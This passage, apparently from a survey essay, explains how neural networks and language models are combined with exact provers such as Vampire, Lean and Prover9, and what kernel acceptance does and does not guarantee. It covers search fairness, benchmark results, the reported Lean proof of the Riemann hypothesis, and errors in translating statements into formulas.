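It follows that every accepted step, finished subgoal and stored lemma has a proof that the kernel accepts. The theorem is hardly necessary for the final answer, because the program submits the assembled proof to the kernel again before returning it. It matters more for failed attempts, because a subgoal proved along the way is a correct lemma that later attempts can use. The theorem establishes only that the kernel accepts these proofs, so we also need the kernel to be sound to conclude that they are valid.

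### How a network can starve the search

The separation result doesn't cover completeness. Vampire, a leading automatic prover for first-order logic, works by saturation. It negates the conjecture, turns the negation and the premises into clauses, and derives new clauses until it reaches a contradiction. At each step it selects one waiting clause, combines it with the clauses selected earlier, and adds the results to the waiting clauses. A neural network can choose which clause Vampire selects next.

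Suppose the conjecture is "wet" and the premises are these:

```
even(0)
even(X + 2)  if  even(X)
rain
wet  if  rain
```

A network that scores every clause about even numbers above all others makes the prover derive even(2), even(4), even(6) and so on forever. Each of these clauses is valid, but the prover never selects "rain", so it never finds the short proof.

A fair schedule prevents the prover from passing over a clause forever. The network chooses the clause in nine out of ten steps, and in every tenth step the prover selects the clause that has waited longest. If m older clauses are waiting ahead of a clause, the prover selects it within 10(m + 1) steps, because new clauses are always younger and never add to m. A proof contains finitely many clauses, so applying this bound to each in turn shows that the prover eventually completes the proof. The argument assumes that the inference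 rules are complete and that the prover deletes only redundant clauses.

The wait for a needed clause to be selected can be extremely long. Suppose each selection produces 20 new clauses and the network never picks the ones the proof needs. A clause that appears at step n then has about 19n older clauses ahead of it, so the prover selects it around step 191n. If the first needed clause appears at step 1, the prover selects it at about step 191. It selects a clause derived from that one at about step 36,000, the next at about step 7 million, and the one after that at about step 1.3 billion. The prover is complete in the limit, but it may miss a four-step proof if it has only ten seconds to run.

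Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in a Unified Geometry State*, get a similar property from a formula. Their geometry solver, Omni-Geo, rates each possible action by the average value of the positions it has led to, plus a bonus:

```
bonus = 1.5 · P · √N / (1 + n)
```

Here P is the prior probability of the action, N is the number of visits to the current position, and n is the number of times the solver has tried the action there. If P is above zero, the bonus for a neglected action grows without limit as N increases, so the solver eventually tries it. With P = 0.001, the bonus reaches 1, the highest average value possible, after about 440,000 visits, but the solver has about ten minutes per problem. The formula also applies only to actions on the list, so it can't help with a construction that the network never proposes.

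### Neural clause selection in Vampire

How much a network helps within a fixed time has to be measured by experiment. In *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*, Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026) replaced Vampire's clause selection with a network of about 250,000 parameters. A graph network processes the input clauses once. Recursive networks then compute a vector for each new clause from its parents and the terms it contains, and a small final network turns that vector into a score.

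To train the network, they ran Vampire on many problems and recorded which clauses were waiting at each selection and which of them ended up in the proof. The loss is lower when the network scores the clauses in the proof above the others. They then ran Vampire again with the trained network, collected new proofs, and repeated this for 25 rounds. Vampire had about 12 seconds per problem. The table gives the number of problems solved. TPTP is a standard library of problems for provers, and the other collections come from three proof assistants.

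| Collection | Problems | Default Vampire | With the network | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPTP (used in training) | 15,500 | 8,511 | 10,864 | 27.6% |
| Mizar (held out) | 5,000 | 1,543 | 3,101 | 101.0% |
| Isabelle (held out) | 5,000 | 2,178 | 2,715 | 24.7% |
| Coq (held out) | 5,000 | 399 | 772 | 93.5% |

These gains did not transfer between collections. Networks trained on one collection made Vampire perform worse than its default setting on the others, except that the TPTP network helped with Mizar problems. That advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the TPTP problems that come from Mizar. They suspect that the networks mostly learn how each collection encodes its problems. A single network trained on all four collections achieved between 95.3% and 101.4% of the four specialised networks' results. The failed transfer doesn't affect soundness, because a network trained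 on the wrong problems makes Vampire miss proofs but can't make it produce an invalid one.

The system has a single queue ordered by score, with no steps reserved for the oldest clause, so the fairness argument doesn't apply. Age is one of the network's inputs, but it need not affect the score. Users of Vampire often give up completeness anyway. The researchers searched for five settings that complement one another well, and all five use incomplete rules for deciding which parts of a clause may take part in an inference.

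Another experiment removed the restrictions that normally keep Vampire from deriving too many clauses. The unrestricted prover solved 40.4% of TPTP without the network and 61.3% with it, compared with 55.3% for the default prover without a network. Good clause selection can therefore make up for a very wasteful set of inference rules.

The advantage shrinks when Vampire tries many settings in sequence, as it does in competitions. After 20 days of searching for good settings, the best schedule that could use networks solved 4.1% more problems than the best one without them. With 12 seconds per problem, the difference was 12.2%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from finding the same proofs sooner.

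### Provers that write Lean

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof brought this design to wide attention in 2024. A language model proposes proof steps, a tree search explores them, and Lean checks the result. The model then trains on the accepted proofs, so it can prove harder statements in the next round. Ye and colleagues note that AlphaProof also keeps adapting while it works on a difficult problem. A statement mistranslated into Lean does little harm in this training, because the model can still learn from a correct proof of it.

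At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a companion system for geometry solved a fourth, together enough for a silver medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. According to the Lean project's timeline, the AlphaProof paper appeared in *Nature* in November 2025, and another system, AxiomProver, solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam, a university competition, while it was taking place.

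Many current provers use a general language model and put more effort into organising the search. Ye and colleagues ran several such systems with the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, and similar budgets. The table gives the percentage of problems each system solved in three competition sets.

| System | Putnam | Olympiad | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone, 16 attempts | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
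| Hilbert | 55.5 | 33.3 | 49.0 |
| LEAP | 64.7 | 36.7 | 50.0 |
| ProofEvolve | 71.2 | 53.3 | 49.0 |

The same kernel checked every proof, so all four systems are equally sound and differ only in how many theorems they prove. ProofEvolve solved 32 of the 60 olympiad problems on average, but only 9 when it could not use Lean's error messages to repair rejected steps.

In *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?*, fine-tuning general models on Lean proofs raised the share of problems they solved by 33 to 38 percentage points. Giving a model relevant theorems from a library or a knowledge graph never added more than 3 points, although models solved different problems with different kinds of help.

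Provers often begin with a sketch, in which Lean's keyword "sorry" marks each unproved subgoal. Lean can check that the subgoals together imply the theorem before anyone has proved them. *Gödel's Poetry* (Davis, 2025) gives GPT-5's sketch of a proof that there are infinitely many primes. Two of its five subgoals are the same trivial statement, that a certain product exists. The last is the theorem itself, although a proof of it may use the other four. A sketch can therefore be valid without making the problem much easier.

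ProofEvolve ranks unfinished proofs by a score that such sketches can inflate. A proved goal scores 1, an untouched goal scores 0, and a goal split into subgoals gets the average of their scores. Proving the two trivial subgoals in Davis's example would give the sketch a score of 0.4. The previous section showed that averages make poor proof checkers, but ProofEvolve uses the average only to decide where to search next. The score reaches 1 exactly when every necessary subgoal has a proof, so a misleading score wastes search time but doesn't affect validity.

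### The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis

By late 2026, AI systems were writing Lean proofs too long for anyone to read. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely on its own, took 11 days to produce a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians also began to wait for Lean verification before announcing results. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster published three results on fluid equations in September but held back a fourth because its Lean verification was not finished.

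On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. It came as a Lean library of 17 million lines, and the Lean community confirmed it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for full confidence:

- The statement is correct. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
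- The library compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same raw proof file.
- The library proves that statement. Two independent tools compared the final theorem with a separate file that imports only Mathlib.
- The proof is valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks on university servers with the help of Claude Code. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that Lean's kernel accepted each of them again in a separate run. A second kernel, nanoda, checked the 1,484,729 declarations on which the main theorems depend and found no errors. A shortened proof of about 76,000 lines appeared five days after the original release and also passed his checks.

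None of this required anyone to understand the proof. Rubinstein is also writing an explanation for human readers, with the help of several AI models. The second draft is 265 pages long and derives the hypothesis from thirteen assumptions that it doesn't prove outright, relying on the Lean library for the rest. At the time of that draft, mathematicians knew that the theorem was true but could not yet follow the whole argument on paper.

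### What acceptance leaves open

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. The developers of Rocq keep a public list of critical bugs in their system, and over its history they have found about one a year. A search program that tries millions of proofs is more likely to run into such a bug than a human mathematician, who is unlikely to do so by accident. If the search program also trains on which proofs the kernel accepts, training will reinforce whatever got a false proof accepted.

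The usual defence is to keep the kernel small. The programs that search for proofs, simplify formulas or call language models can be large and unreliable, because the kernel checks their output. Independent checkers also help, because a false proof would have to exploit a bug in each of them. One can also prove a checker correct, as Desmartin and colleagues did with a checker for Marabou's certificates. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, also come with formal proofs of correctness.

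Added axioms are another way to get a false theorem past a correct kernel. Lean lets anyone declare a statement as an axiom, and a false axiom may entail anything. The placeholder "sorry" has the same effect because it makes Lean accept a statement without a proof. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used deep in the library. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, and Rubinstein found that the Riemann proof depends on no others.

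The command "native_decide" is a less obvious case. It settles a question by running compiled code, which is fast, but it adds an axiom that trusts the compiler's result. The compiler is much larger than the kernel, so more could go wrong. Ye and colleagues therefore exclude proofs that use this command. They also rechecked more than 400 accepted proofs, listing the axioms each one used, and found no false acceptances.

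The hardest errors to exclude are in the statement itself. Suppose someone types one wrong letter in the grandfather rule:

```
grandfather(X, Y)  if  father(X, Z) and parent(W, Y)
```

An exact checker now accepts a proof from father(ned, todd) and parent(homer, bart) that Ned is Bart's grandfather. The proof is valid because the premises as written entail the conclusion, but the author meant different premises.

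In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different. A theorem can also have assumptions that contradict each other, which makes it true but useless.

Sometimes an important definition in a formal proof is only a placeholder. In *MENTA v6*, González (2025) announced a Lean formalisation of a condition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, with no "sorry". A reader on the forum soon pointed to a line that introduced a stub for the zeta function, so the kernel had correctly checked theorems about the stub rather than the zeta function itself.

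Alpöge's proof therefore had to be compared with Mathlib. A library of 17 million lines could define "zeta" or "zero" in its own way, so that its final theorem looked right but meant something else. The comparison tools rule this out by checking that the theorem is exactly the one stated in a short separate file. Anthropic calls one of these tools, comparator, the standard validation tool, and had used it in August for a weaker result about the zeta function.

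People then need to review only the statement and the definitions behind it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes how the statement of the Riemann hypothesis and the definitions it uses were added to Mathlib. In this version, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. Reviewers have to consider details such as the exception for s = 1. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but a function in Lean must return a value for every input.

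For less famous theorems, there may be no experts with time to review the statement. In Davis's system, one language model translates an informal theorem into Lean, and a second checks whether the translation preserves the meaning. If the second model rejects the translation, the translation starts over. Because the second model is a learned checker, it can accept a wrong translation, and the kernel will then check a proof of the wrong theorem.

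### Premises in ordinary language

In mathematics, thousands of readers can use one careful translation of a statement into formulas. When the premises come from a contract or a medical record, each new question needs its own translation, usually by a language model. An exact prover then guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the formulas it receives.

Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, measured how often this goes wrong. Their system answers whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain given some English premises, in three stages:

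1. A language model writes a series of claims, states which premises or earlier claims support each one, and gives its own verdict.
2. The system translates each claim and its supports into first-order logic, and the prover Prover9 tries to derive the claim. Claims that fail drop out.
3. If the model's verdict is "uncertain", Prover9 tries to derive the conclusion, and then its negation, from the premises and the remaining claims. A verdict of "true" or "false" stands without this test.

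Averaged over five language models, the system answered 88.4% of questions correctly on FOLIO, a set of expert-written problems, and 78.8% on ProverQA, which requires long chains of reasoning. The best competing methods reached 83.1% and 73.9%. On ProverQA, the models' own verdicts were right only 65.0% of the time, mostly because they answered "uncertain" when an answer did follow. On average, 93% of the steps they wrote passed the prover's test. The models' main problem was completeness, since they took sensible steps but stopped too early, and the prover often finished the argument.

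The system as a whole isn't sound. Only 378 of its 4,085 answers came from the prover in the third stage, and the rest were the language model's own verdicts. Prover9 had found a proof for each of the 378, but 52 of these answers (about 14%) were wrong. In 19 of those 52 cases, the model's original answer of "uncertain" had been correct.

Contradictory translations caused 41 of the 52 errors. A translation can introduce a contradiction by treating an exclusive "either … or" as allowing both. For example, suppose the premises say that guests who bring either a cake or a gift, but not both, win a prize. They also say that Ann brings both and wins no prize. If the translation drops "but not both", the formulas imply that Ann wins a prize and that she doesn't. No interpretation makes all these formulas true, so they entail every conclusion, including unrelated ones such as "Ann is the mayor of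 Springfield".

Prover9 tries to prove the conclusion first, and the system answers "true" as soon as it finds a proof. If it always tried to prove the negation as well, it could often prove both, which would expose the contradiction. This test takes little compute, and I expect it would catch many of the 41 errors. It would miss some when the prover runs out of time, and it would not catch a translation that is consistent but wrong.

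Checking individual steps reduces the number of correct answers that the system changes to wrong ones. When Canoğlu and Qara let every proposed claim into the third stage, including those that had failed the prover's test, that number rose from 19 to 89.

Other systems check every change to a shared symbolic state. In CPUNeSy, introduced in the first section, Li and colleagues restrict which facts the language model may enter. In the family example, the model could add father and parent facts from a text but no grandfather facts, because "grandfather" is the head of a rule. Every grandfather conclusion must therefore come from applying the rule.

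In Omni-Geo, the language model may propose an underived equation, which the solver marks as an open obligation until the problem's conditions or later derivations establish it. Xu and colleagues prove that derivations are sound relative to the translated problem and any obligations that remain open. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the solver averaged 90.8% on three sets of geometry problems, compared with 70.5% for the model alone. The average fell to 81.3% when the solver translated each problem in a single pass, without feedback and repair. Much of the accuracy therefore depends on the translation stage, which the soundness theorem does not cover.

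CPUNeSy's soundness theorem also assumes a reliable check of each premise against its source, and Li and colleagues do not show that their experiments with ordinary language meet this assumption. They translate each text twice and withhold the answer if the two results disagree. For one model, on a set of questions about contracts, rechecking the facts against the text removed a quarter of the wrong answers that had survived this comparison, but the system then answered fewer questions. More votes reduce only random errors. If the model misreads 5% of the texts in the same way every time, the error rate falls toward 5% as the number of votes grows, but never below it.
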